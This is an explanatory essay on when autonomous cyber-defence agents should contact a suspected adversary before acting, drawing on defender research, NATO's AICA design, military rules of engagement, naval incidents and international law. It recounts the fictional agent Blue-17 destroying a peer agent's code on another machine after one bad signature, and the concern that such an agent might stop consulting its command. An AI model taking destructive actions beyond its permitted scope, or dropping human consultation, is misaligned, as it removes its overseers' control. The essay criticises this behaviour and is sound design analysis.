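# Rules of engagement for autonomous defensive agents: when to communicate with an adversary before taking countermeasures

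## What an automated defender is, and the choice it faces

An autonomous defensive agent, or defender for short, is software that detects suspicious activity on a computer system, then chooses and carries out responses without a human ordering each step. Companies and armed forces want such software because attacks can move faster than on-call staff can respond. The owner decides in advance which responses the defender may use, which it may never use, which need a person's approval, and under what conditions. These instructions are called rules of engagement, a term borrowed from the military. Some responses are countermeasures, which harm or hinder whoever is behind the activity. Before taking a countermeasure, the defender must choose whether to contact that party first, to ask, warn, test or bargain, or to act without contact.

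Suppose that at two in the morning a service account (a login that belongs to a program and not to a person) starts copying customer records at a company. The password is right. The account normally runs a backup of the billing system and has never touched these records before. The party behind the copying, the actor, could be any of these:

- A thief who has stolen the account's password. Every minute of copying is a loss.
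- A security tester whom the company has hired to behave like a thief, under a written authorisation that the night shift may never have seen.
- A faulty script. An engineer changed a setting that afternoon, and the backup now points at the wrong table. There is no intent behind it, and nothing that could read a message.
- Another organisation's AI agent that has strayed. A supplier might have given a language-model agent (a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools) the job of reconciling invoices, and the agent went looking for data well beyond the job. It can read a message and answer it. It also has a controller, the person or organisation that runs it and could stop it.

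Only the thief is an adversary, but for the first few minutes the logs may look the same in all four cases. Suspending the account stops the copying, whoever is doing it. It also stops the billing backup, and it may end a test the company paid for or interrupt a supplier partway through the month's accounts.

### How a defender works

Engineers commonly break the defender's work into a cycle of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. In the night-time case, the defender first collects the database log, the login times and the network traffic. It then compares them with what the account usually does and estimates how likely the activity is to be hostile. In planning, it lists the possible responses and weighs what each would achieve against what it would disrupt. Finally, it sends the command, such as one to suspend the account, and monitors the effect as the next cycle begins. Asking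 the actor a question would fit into the same cycle. The defender would weigh the question against other responses during planning, then monitor for a reply or silence.

Defenders differ mostly in how they turn analysis into a decision. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks against them, distinguishes scripted agents, agents that plan from a model of the network, reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents. A scripted or rule-based defender follows steps that a person wrote beforehand, such as suspending a service account if it reads a table outside its permitted list. Anyone can read the rules and predict the result, but the rules cover only what their author thought of.

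A reinforcement-learning defender learns its policy by trial and error. Its designers build a simulated network, run a simulated attacker in it and score every outcome, and over many runs the software settles on the actions that produce the highest total. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) used a simulator called Cyberwheel, in which the defender loses points as the attacker progresses, from 1 point when the attacker finds out which machines are switched on to 50 when it knocks out the target service. The defender gains 15 points for blocking the attacker's spread. If it isolates a machine, it loses 1 point at once and a little more at every later step, plus a further 10 if nobody had compromised that machine. Policies of this kind are fitted to the network they were trained on, and Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah retrained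 theirs for each network size they tried (15, 100 and 1,010 machines).

They then gave the same job to language models without any further training. Each model received the alerts as text and returned a decision in a fixed format. The best result came from Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model, which limited the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps on all three networks and kept the final damage near zero. Smaller models and some models specialised in security defended less well as the network grew. However, the attacker was a script, and the defender could only plant a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing, so the experiment could not have shown whether communicating with the attacker before acting helps.

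Speed and trust are still reasons not to run a language model in a deployed defender. Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, cite both as reasons to consult the model only during training and discard it before deployment. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach and compresses a language model's defensive policy into an agent with 64,910 parameters, several orders of magnitude smaller than the original model. An agent of that size can trigger a prepared message to an adversary, but it would need another component to interpret a reply in ordinary prose.

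Defenders running on real networks in 2026 are more conservative. Microsoft sells one whose "automatic attack disruption" feature correlates signals from devices, email and user accounts into a single incident, works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. Containment means limiting what the attacker can reach or do without destroying it or acting outside the defender's own systems. The feature detects attacks using machine learning, including small language models, and responds from a menu of actions: cutting a device off from other machines, suspending an account, or blocking a user on protected devices. Security staff can undo all of these actions, and none of them sends a message to the attacker.

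Reinforcement learning has progressed more slowly. In an earlier survey, the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called it the leading approach to autonomous cyber defence but judged its capabilities rudimentary compared with the complexity of real networks.

Staying silent also has limits, because attackers can learn about a countermeasure when it blocks them. In one case that Microsoft describes, attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt a company's devices about half an hour after their activity began. The defender had already marked the account as malicious, and containing it protected the enrolled devices. Later the same day, the attackers came back through other stolen accounts and tried to get round the protection, although the defender had sent them no message.

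### NATO's design and the case of Blue-17

A more ambitious design comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out a template of functions that software from different member states could share. They assume that enemy malware will get onto the computers of a vehicle or drone, that jamming may cut the link to headquarters, and that nobody on board will have the skill or time to respond, so the agent must work alone. It may delete or quarantine software, but only under rules of engagement and on the computer where it resides. It must also stay hidden, because malware that knows about the agent will try to destroy it. No agent with these abilities existed when the group wrote.

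AICA has five main functions. Sensing and world state identification, planning and action selection, and action execution make up the working cycle. Learning adjusts the agent's knowledge based on results. The fifth function is collaboration and negotiation, and its name suggests that it could include talking to an intruder.

The agent's negotiation function exchanges information with other friendly agents, a command node or a human operator, not with an adversary. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent as negotiating "with its partners". The negotiation service returns the usual responses of a bargaining protocol (accept, reject, propose), but agents must authenticate each other before they use it. The design expects friendly forces to share cryptographic keys beforehand, so an unknown party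 cannot begin negotiating.

AICA communicates with the enemy through deception. Its list of actions includes deploying fake files, web services and industrial controls to slow an attacker down and identify it. One appendix proposes using captured malware as a communication channel to the attacker. The defender lets the malware steal login details for a decoy server, and the attacker follows them there. Yet Theron and colleagues also require that the agent not deceive "other agents nor human operators", which makes sense only if every other agent is a partner. AICA distinguishes only partners and enemy malware, so it has no category for the supplier's stray AI agent.

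*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) tells a short story, reprinted in the AICA report, about such an agent at work. The agent, Blue-17, guards a military device, perhaps an Android phone, and Red-35 is the malware that gets into it.

| Elapsed time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | Red-35 infiltrates the device and Blue-17 does not notice |
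| 0.2 s | Red-35 begins its work; Blue-17 detects an activity and predicts a probable compromise |
| 0.22 s | Blue-17 contacts its command node |
| 3 s | With no reply, Blue-17 contacts two peer agents, Blue-19 and Blue-23 |
| 10 s | Blue-17 stops waiting |
| 12 s | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communication |
| 23 s | A late reply from Blue-23 arrives, and its signature is invalid |
| 28 s | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code, then overwrites it with a copy of itself |

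The three authors state that the durations only illustrate the flow of time and do not represent the speed of any real system, so the table is evidence only of what designers had in mind. Almost ten of the first twelve seconds go on questions. Blue-17 puts every question to a friend and never asks Red-35 anything. It is unsure of its own judgement throughout, and asks for verification before doing anything destructive. When no answer comes, it diverts Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, to watch what Red-35 does.

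The ending is harder to defend. Blue-17 receives one message with a bad signature from its peer Blue-23, concludes that Blue-23 may have been compromised by the enemy, and wipes it five seconds later. On a jammed network, a message damaged in transit would also fail the signature check, yet Blue-17 does not ask Blue-23 to resend it. Blue-17 also destroys code on a computer other than its own, which is hard to reconcile with the architecture's own limit on destructive actions. De Lucia and colleagues mention an alternative, a semi-autonomous agent that refers cases of low or moderate confidence to a human analyst. The reprint in Kott and colleagues raises the related concern that an agent learning from experience might find requests to headquarters generally fruitless and stop making them.

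### Two ways to be wrong

A defender commits a false positive when it acts against harmless activity that it has classified as hostile, and a false negative when it misses an attack. Lowering a given detector's threshold for action catches more attacks, such as data theft, but also more harmless activity, such as backups.

False positives are hard to avoid because hostile activity is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 account sessions run in a night and 10 of them are hostile. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only one harmless session in a thousand still raises about 100 false alarms, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are false. To get that share down to 1%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in a million. Microsoft claims, based on its own production data, that at least 99% of its containment actions hit real threats. It tests new detectors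 without letting them act and releases only those that pass.

Better detection helps less with security testers. A company pays a good tester to act like a thief, so the two leave the same traces. The difference is a document authorizing the test, which doesn't appear in any log. The defender can be told about it beforehand, or it can ask. Microsoft lets customers exclude chosen accounts, devices and addresses from automatic action but recommends against it, because an attacker can use any exclusion to hide from the defender. An adversary may also cause false positives on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training body, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the automatic response to disable every user account.

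Leaving a hostile actor alone can be just as irreversible. In another intrusion that Microsoft describes, the abused account's first malicious action had already exposed the credentials of every user in the directory, and it was no longer feasible to prevent total compromise. Questioning the actor after that point would not have helped. The defender did revoke an administrator's sessions during the attack.

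Asking has a price too, and one of AICA's appendices puts it into a formula. AGENTX, a small demonstration agent, manages honeypots and calls other agents or humans for help when it sees an attack. Its reward is

R = a · (honeypot events / security events) + b · (change in resources / total resources) + c · (justified calls for help / false calls for help)

where a, b and c set the weight of each part. Ten justified calls and one false one give the last fraction a value of 10; a second false call halves it. (With no false calls at all the fraction has no value, which a working version would have to repair.) The same logic applies to a defender that wakes a supplier's engineer at two in the morning over a faulty script.

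### Four kinds of contact

In a query, the defender openly asks the actor or its controller for identity, purpose or authorisation, such as which job the service account is running and who approved it. In a covert probe, the defender hides its purpose and places something where the actor can find it, to see how the actor behaves. This might be a file of fake passwords that a backup would have no reason to open. In a warning, the defender tells the actor what it will do unless the copying stops, and no answer is needed. In bargaining, the defender makes an offer that depends on what the actor does in return, perhaps to restore access for the supplier's agent once its controller has deleted the copies.

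A query, a warning and a covert probe rest on different assumptions about the actor. A query is of little use unless someone can check the answer, since a thief will also claim to be running the backup. A warning must reach something that can understand it and has a reason to care, which rules out the script. A covert probe needs no cooperation, which probably explains why it is the only one of these to appear in AICA. In an example from Kott and colleagues, the vehicle is parked at its base and nothing is urgent when the agent meets a familiar attack. The agent plants a mock password file. If the intruder opens it, the agent makes more; if not, it tries a file that appears to hold classified material. When the same agent finds an altered system file and the vehicle may be in combat, it restores the file from a backup at once.

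## Warning before force in military rules and international law

Military commanders have long had to decide whether to warn a possible adversary before using force. When a warship's commander sees an unknown aircraft approaching, they must decide whether to call it on the radio or shoot, and the wrong choice either way can kill people. Governments issue rules of engagement to guide that decision, and under the published rules described below, commanders are to warn first if they have time. The law on state responsibility has a separate rule about giving notice, which applies when one state retaliates against another's unlawful conduct without using force.

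### The American Standing Rules of Engagement

US forces outside American territory operate under a permanent set of rules in both peacetime and war. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the version described here in June 2005 as instruction CJCSI 3121.01B. The Department of Defense (2023) released it with many passages removed in response to a freedom-of-information request. The core policy is unclassified so that American commanders can use it to write common rules with allies.

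The Standing Rules allow self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. It also includes force that impedes US forces in their duties. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against the same targets. "Imminent" does not have to mean immediate, and a commander at any level may make the judgement from the facts known at the time, so a captain doesn't have to wait until a missile has been launched.

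Once a hostile act or hostile intent exists, three principles apply:

- **De-escalation:** when time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw or stop.
- **Necessity:** force is allowed while the hostile act or hostile intent continues.
- **Proportionality:** the response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what is needed to respond decisively.

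The warning comes late in this sequence, after the commander has judged a force hostile. It is meant to give that force a way out, not to identify it. If a higher authority has declared a force hostile, US forces may engage it without waiting for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent.

Under the same document, when a foreign force threatens Americans or their property at sea, the US commander determines whether the force has hostile intent, then establishes the exact location and what legal authority the foreign state may have there. When appropriate, the commander also tries to ask the foreign force why it is acting, because it might be making a lawful arrest. A defender faces much the same problem with a hired security tester, whose apparent attack may be authorized. If a foreign ship is already hauling up lost US government equipment, the commander radios that the property belongs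 to the United States, asks the ship to stop, and insists on the return of anything it has recovered.

The air rules give the fullest list of innocent explanations. Before firing in self-defence, a commander should consider whether the aircraft might be civilian, in distress, lost, flown by a defector, hijacked, unmanned, or drifting with nobody in control. Where feasible, a pilot flies up to an unidentified aircraft to look at it and tries not to startle the crew, so that they see the encounter as a routine check.

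None of these rules specifies how many minutes or seconds count as "time permitting". A ship's captain can judge that in the moment and answer for the decision afterwards, but the owner of an automated defender has to decide it in advance.

### The Sanremo Handbook

Most countries classify their rules of engagement, which makes it hard to teach them to a class of officers from different countries. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) tries to solve this with an unclassified menu of numbered rules that any country can adapt. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and US armed forces, and the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, published it. The handbook has no legal force of its own.

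The Handbook's instruction on warnings is almost the same as the American one. Forces should warn whoever is threatening them where time and operational circumstances permit. Unlike the American core policy, the Handbook permits force in self-defence only if peaceful alternatives have run out, are unavailable, or would not be enough to protect the forces. A commander who skips a warning therefore needs a reason to think it would have failed or come too late.

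The two documents also differ on actions that the rules don't mention. The Standing Rules are permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless someone has restricted it. The Handbook is restrictive, so beyond self-defence a commander has no authority to take an action that the rules don't mention. The restrictive default seems safer for software, because a program that searches for permitted actions may find ones that its owner never thought to forbid. The Handbook also requires every set of rules to contain an entry on warnings, even if the entry prohibits them, so whoever writes the rules can't omit the subject by accident.

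Cole and colleagues define hostile intent as a combination of capability and intention. Possible signs include aiming weapons, flying an attack profile, coming within weapon range and directing targeting radar at a ship, but no checklist is conclusive. To help clarify intent, they recommend "proactive measures": asking, warning, signalling with lights or noise, putting up barriers, changing course to see whether the other party follows, switching on fire-control radar, and firing warning shots. A warning therefore also tests intent, because the commander revises the estimate after seeing how the other party responds.

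In the model query, the ship tells an unidentified contact that it is approaching a warship and asks it to respond, identify itself and state its intentions. In the model warning, the ship adds that the contact is in danger and gives it two ways to comply, either answering by radio or turning onto a stated course. Turning away is useful evidence because the ship can see it on radar without any conversation. An intruder that stops copying files after a warning has also complied visibly, whatever it writes back.

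The Handbook allows failure to respond to count as evidence of hostile intent. Copying this into a defender's rules would cause trouble, because an innocent party can have orders not to answer. Cole and colleagues' own sample replies for warships, for example, allow a crew to give its nationality and hull number and then decline to say more.

Silence is stronger evidence of hostility when harmless actors usually reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one suspicious actor in ten is hostile and that 95% of hostile actors ignore a query. If 90% of harmless actors also ignore it, because most of them are scripts, silence raises the probability of hostility only from 10% to about 10.5%. If just 10% of harmless actors ignore it, silence raises the probability to about 51%. A defender that doesn't know how often harmless actors ignore queries learns almost nothing from silence, and may give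 it too much weight by treating it as hostile.

The Handbook lists illuminating a ship with targeting radar as a sign of hostile intent, but it also lists switching on fire-control radar as a way to test or warn someone. Two nervous crews following this guidance could each mistake the other's warning for preparation for an attack.

Other warnings are meant for bystanders. Under the Handbook's checklist for planned attacks in wartime, the attacker should, where circumstances permit, warn civilians whom the attack may affect before going ahead. For similar reasons, a company about to shut down a server used by several suppliers could owe them a message, whether or not it says anything to the intruder.

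### What changes in cyberspace doctrine

In the Handbook's brief discussion of cyberspace, Cole and colleagues note that computer operations often involve no physical force, which makes hostile acts or intent harder to recognise. They suggest judging these by severity, immediacy, directness and effects. Their model rule on active defence lets a force respond to unauthorised activity inside friendly networks once a named authority has approved the response. The rule does not include a warning to the intruder, but the Handbook's general entry on warnings still applies.

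The released copy of the American chapter on information operations is even less informative, because most of its passage on network defence is missing. Two surviving lines, evidently from a list of possible responses, mention finding the source of the hostile act and affecting adversary or intermediary systems "temporarily and minimally". Another passage singles out actions that non-hostile forces are likely to perceive as American hostile intent. It is unknown whether the missing text covers messages to the attacker.

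*Joint Publication 3-12 Cyberspace Operations* (2018), part of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's public doctrine, places most weight on attribution, meaning working out who is responsible for an attack. It describes attribution as "crucial" for any response outside the defended network that goes beyond authorised self-defence. Without it, a military might strike a hospital's server because an attacker had routed traffic through it. A cyber unit may also need to identify an attacker before it can contact them, whereas a ship can call an unknown aircraft and learn its identity from the answer.

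The same document gives two reasons for secrecy. Every part of cyberspace runs on equipment in some country, so American forces operating abroad may have to work without the knowledge of the country where the equipment is. Using a tool that exploits a technical flaw may also reveal how the tool works and spoil it for future missions. Both reasons weigh against giving a warning specific enough to be useful, although a bare demand to stop reveals much less.

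According to Federal News Network's reporting on the 2013 edition, some rules of engagement also let the military attack an attacker as part of defending its networks, and such a response could amount to a use of force. The current text may differ on any of these points. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), the Pentagon revised the publication in December 2022 and made the new version available only to people with Defense Department access cards, although it is unclassified.

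### Stark, Vincennes and B-59

Three incidents show how warnings have worked when lives depended on them. On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft approached the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf. The crew had been following reports of the aircraft for more than half an hour. Iraqi pilots often attacked ships in the Gulf that traded with Iran, and the crew did not expect this one to attack an American ship. They twice radioed the pilot to ask him to identify himself, and the second time they also asked his intentions, but he never answered. Two Exocet missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors, and the crew never fired a weapon.

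The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, estimated that the aircraft released its missiles at about 22 and 15 miles. In its first radio query, the ship put the aircraft at about 12 miles. If those distances are right, the ship sent the query after the attack had begun. The investigators blamed the ship's leaders for failing to use the defences they had, and found that the rules of engagement would have allowed them to act. The case shows how a crew can spend its last usable minutes on a query when it should be preparing its defences, but it doesn't show that the query caused the loss. The crew could have prepared the defences while querying the aircraft.

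After the attack on the Stark, captains in the Gulf were under strong pressure not to let an aircraft get so close again. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that both military and civilian planes used. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing on its scheduled route to Dubai, but the crew of the Vincennes took it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. They sent repeated warnings, received no reply and shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

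Most of those warnings went out on the military distress frequency, which the airliner had no equipment to receive. The others used the international civil distress frequency, but they addressed an unidentified Iranian aircraft by its course and speed and did not give the flight's identification code. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, noted that the ship gave the aircraft's speed over the ground, while a pilot's instruments show speed through the air. The crew may have been busy with air traffic control, or heard a warning and not recognised it as meant for them. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

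The Vincennes formally did much of what the Sanremo guidance recommended two decades later. It warned repeatedly on recognised channels and waited for an answer. But the captain could infer almost nothing from the silence, since an airliner's crew was bound to ignore a military frequency and quite likely to miss an ambiguous call on a civil one. The warnings did harm if the ship's crew took the lack of reply as confirmation of what they already believed. Checking whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have been a better test, and the ship's own recorded data showed that it was climbing.

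The US Navy's warning to the Soviet submarine B-59 was itself dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Navy wanted Soviet submarines near its blockade line to surface and identify themselves. The US government told the Soviet government that American ships would drop a few small explosive charges as harmless signals, and that a submarine that heard them should surface heading east. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers tracking B-59 dropped practice depth charges and hand grenades around the submarine, whose crew had apparently never received the message.

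The submarine's crew had spent days in severe heat with failing batteries and bad air, out of contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to other officers, among them Vasili Arkhipov. Others who served in the Soviet submarine force have disputed how close Savitsky came to firing, and the story relies heavily on Orlov's memory decades later. The submarine surfaced that evening.

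The signal worked only if the submarine's crew knew a code that had been sent to their government three days earlier. Otherwise, they would hear only explosions. Cole and colleagues still include warnings to make a submarine surface among their model rules, and leave each force to specify the circumstances. A defender that "signals" an intruder by slowing its connection, killing one of its processes or scanning the machine it came from risks the same confusion, because the program or person at the other end may see only an attack.

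### Notice before countermeasures in the legal sense

International law has a more formal duty to communicate, but it covers a narrower situation. When one state breaks an obligation it owes to another, the injured state may respond with an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty commitment. Lawyers call this response a countermeasure. It must fall short of force, be proportionate to the injury, and aim to make the first state comply, not to punish it.

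The standard text is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them as evidence of customary law. Article 52 sets out what an injured state must do before it takes countermeasures in the legal sense:

1. It must call on the responsible state to stop the wrongful act and make good the harm.
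2. It must notify that state of any decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate.

An injured state may take urgent countermeasures that are necessary to preserve its rights without first giving notice and offering negotiations. As the article is worded, it must still call on the other state to comply before acting. The Commission's commentary explains that a state that expects its bank assets to be frozen can move them out of the country very quickly, so notice could defeat its own purpose. The injured state must suspend its countermeasures if the wrongful act has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.

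The same reasoning applies readily to computers. An intruder who learns that the defender is about to cut off a server can move to another one, much as the state in the example moves its money. The disagreement is over how far this excuses acting without warning.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, was written by a group of legal experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It normally requires an injured state to give notice before responding, but allows the state to skip notice when action is urgent or when notice would make the response useless. The second exception is broader than urgency, since it would cover a cyber operation that depends on surprise even if the injured state had weeks to prepare.

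Governments divide roughly along the same line, with some going further than the experts:

| State | Published position on prior notice |
|---|---|
| United States (2016) | The injured state must generally make a prior demand; whether a demand is sufficient depends on the circumstances |
| Netherlands (2019) | Notice is required in principle, except where immediate action is needed |
| France (2019) | Urgent countermeasures without notice may be especially relevant in cyberspace |
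| United Kingdom (2018) | There is no obligation to give notice in every case |
| Israel (2020) | There is no absolute duty to notify in advance |
| Canada (2022) | State practice still has to settle the details of notification |

In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, gave the main argument against a duty to notify, which is that it could force a state to expose highly sensitive capabilities while defending itself against a covert intrusion. The best reply is that countermeasures, in the legal sense, are meant to change the other state's behaviour, and a government that doesn't know why its servers have stopped working may not know what to do differently.

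Article 52 partly answers Wright's objection because it separates the demand to stop from the notice of countermeasures. An injured state can tell another government to stop an intrusion without revealing which system it will disrupt or how. The objection is strong against a detailed announcement of the response but much weaker against a demand to stop. A defender could likewise state what must end without revealing its planned response.

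Article 52 does not apply to most of what a defender does. It binds states, so a company's software has no duty to call on a foreign ministry before it suspends an account. Blocking traffic on one's own network is normally lawful, so even a state's defender would not need the law of countermeasures to justify it. The duty becomes relevant when a state's defender interferes with systems in another country. Private companies that reach outside their own networks face domestic computer-crime law instead.

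### Where the premises fail for software

The maritime rules rely on channels that everyone knows to monitor. The Sanremo model messages use channel 16 for ships and two distress frequencies for aircraft. There is no channel that all programs must monitor. A defender might write to the actor's terminal, return a message in an error response or email the registered owner of an address, but a faulty script would read none of them. The crew of Flight 655 missed the warnings even though there was an agreed civil distress channel, so a warning sent over an improvised channel would probably be even less likely to get through.

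A warning at sea also reaches the right person, the pilot, without the sender knowing who that is, because it is addressed to the aircraft at a particular position and altitude. On a network, the visible source may be a hijacked machine in an uninvolved company, while the person giving the orders is somewhere else. The stolen service account creates a similar problem inside the network, because the owner on record may be asleep and the thief may be reading the owner's mail. A hotline between governments helps only after someone has identified the government responsible, which can take weeks or months, and the intrusion may be over by then.

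If "when time and circumstances permit" is the only test, a fast defender can always claim that it had no time and so avoid the duty to warn. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes, which was enough for a series of radio calls, while Blue-17, the fictional NATO agent, stopped waiting for answers after ten seconds. Some intrusions develop more slowly, such as Microsoft's encryption case, which had a half-hour build-up. The time available for a warning therefore has to be estimated for each kind of activity, based on how quickly the harm would grow.

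A software defender can also suspend an account within seconds, ask its questions and restore access if the answers check out. The crew of the Vincennes had no way to hold an airliner in place while they worked out who was on board. Military rules put the warning before force because a missile strike cannot be undone. When a defender can undo its first response, it has less reason to warn before acting, and it can often ask its questions after the copying has stopped.

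## Defensive responses ordered by reversibility

The reversibility of a defensive response depends on three things:

- the time to undo it, counted from the decision to restore things until they work again
- the residual damage, meaning whatever stays broken or lost after that
- the reach, meaning how far the effects spread to systems that the defender's owner doesn't control

A response is reversible if the first two are small and the effects stay on the owner's systems. Time and damage combine into a rough cost for acting against a harmless actor:

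cost = d · (n + u) + r

where d is the disruption per hour, n is the number of hours until someone notices the mistake, u is the number of hours needed to undo it, and r is the residual damage.

Suppose a defender suspends the account that runs a billing backup at two in the morning. Restoring the account takes five minutes, but if nobody notices until the office opens at eight, the backup is down for six hours and five minutes. A faster undo command would save at most five minutes. Asking the account's owner at two could save most of the six hours, because it shortens n. The formula has no term for reach, since a defender rarely knows what d or r would be on somebody else's machine.

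### From logging to counter-attack

The table lists eight common responses, roughly from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are estimates for an ordinary company network, not measurements.

| Response | Undoing it | What breaks if the actor is harmless | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the activity | Nothing to undo | Nothing, though the logs may capture private data | None |
| Slow it down | Seconds | Jobs run late or fail | Very little |
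| Require fresh authentication | Seconds for a person, longer for a program | Unattended jobs stop | Very little |
| Suspend the session | Seconds to minutes | The job in progress, perhaps leaving a half-written file | The program's memory, if the defender ends the session instead of freezing it |
| Isolate the machine | Minutes, if the control link survives | Everything that depends on the machine | Live connections and the actor's next moves |
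| Revoke credentials | Hours to days | Every program that shares them | Any later use of them by the actor |
| Delete code | Hours to days from a backup, or never | Whatever relied on the code, and data newer than the backup | The code itself and its traces in memory |
| Disable the actor's infrastructure | Often beyond the defender's power | Uninvolved owners and users of the same machines | Records that police or other victims may need |

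Logging does not interfere with the actor, so a thief can go on copying. Slowing the account down gives the defender more time. Suppose a thief is copying a database of a million customer records. At 10,000 records a minute, the theft takes 100 minutes, but at 100 records a minute it takes about a week. Slowing down a harmless backup would make it overrun its night-time slot, and the backup might fail altogether if the program gives up on slow connections.

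A demand for fresh authentication makes the actor log in again, usually with a second proof such as a code from a phone. A thief who has only the password fails the second check. This is the only response in the table that is also a question to the actor. A person loses a few seconds, but a service account has nobody to type in a code, so the demand effectively suspends a script. Passing proves only that the actor holds the right credentials, so a supplier's stray agent could pass and carry on copying.

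Suspending a session stops one piece of work without affecting the rest of the machine. Where the system allows it, freezing the session is better than ending it, because the program's memory may hold encryption keys or the address the data was going to.

Isolation cuts a machine off from the network, except for a link through which the defender still controls it. If that link fails, someone has to go to the machine in person. The contents of disk and memory survive while the machine stays on, but the defender can no longer watch where the actor goes next. Some malware also erases itself when it loses contact with its operator.

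Revoking credentials cancels a password, key or token everywhere it is used. The owner can't safely restore the old credential because a thief may still have it, so someone has to issue a new one and install it in every program that used the old one. Some systems keep accepting revoked access tokens until they expire, so a thief may still have access for a while.

A defender can delete a malicious program, or wipe the whole machine to be sure it is gone. Quarantine moves a suspicious file to where it can't run. This usually stops the file just as well and keeps a copy for investigators, so a defender seldom has a good reason to delete first.

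The last response in the table targets the servers the actor works from. A defender might flood them with traffic, wipe them or take over their web addresses. The defender can stop a flood but can't restore what it has wiped, and the servers may belong to an uninvolved company that the actor broke into.

The order depends on the target of each response, so an owner has to rate the two together. For example, revoking a key that no program uses does less harm than isolating the main database server.

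### When the undo command comes too late

Suppose a hospital's laboratory server, which sends blood-test results to the wards, contacts an unknown address and the defender isolates it. Staff lift the isolation forty minutes later and the server works as before, but in the meantime a doctor has had to treat a bleeding patient without the results. In a factory, a furnace that loses contact with its control room may shut down for safety, and if molten glass sets inside, reconnecting the controller won't save the furnace. The formula above assumes that every hour of disruption does the same harm, but in both cases the harm jumps after a certain point, and the defender may not know where that point is.

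Rik Ferguson of Forescout, a security company, says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in industrial, medical and public-sector systems, "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the ...". He sells security products and cites no case, but the Colonial Pipeline shutdown is a well-known example, though people made the decision. In May 2021, ransomware hit computers at the company, whose pipeline carries much of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down itself, by its own account as a precaution, and began restarting it five days later. By then, petrol stations across the south-east had run dry. The shutdown may have been the right decision, but it shows that even a temporary precaution can do a lot of damage.

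A response can also destroy the means of undoing it. If an attacker tricks a defender into disabling every user account, as the SANS Institute warned could happen, there may be nobody left who can log in and restore them. The usual remedy is an emergency account that the defender can't disable. Any account exempt from the defender's control is useful to an attacker, so the owner has to guard this one more closely than the others.

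### Approving responses in advance

Pre-authorisation is approval given in advance for a defined class of responses, so that no human has to decide at the time. Baldoni (2026) argues for it in *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. A company that hosts an AI agent can often stop it directly, which a government can't do, and agents act faster than officials can meet. He therefore wants governments to set thresholds beforehand at which providers may take narrow, reversible measures on systems they control, such as revoking access, isolating resources, suspending execution and putting a system into a safe mode. If containment needs more than that, public authorities should take over. Entering an adversary's or a third country's infrastructure would always require a government's authorisation.

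Where Baldoni draws the line depends more on who owns the system than on whether the action can be reversed. He lists revoking credentials among the actions a defensive agent may need to take almost instantly, although the damage can take days to repair. Most defenders don't need a government's approval for these actions, because a company may already suspend accounts on its own network, so the network's owner pre-authorises them. Public thresholds would matter more to a cloud provider that has to cut off a paying customer's agent and may have to justify it in court.

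Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds practical conditions in comments published by Global Security Mag. Each pre-approved class should cover low-risk, reversible actions on systems with a known owner. The defender should check each action by fixed rules, and the owner should have tested the rollback, because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still go to a person.

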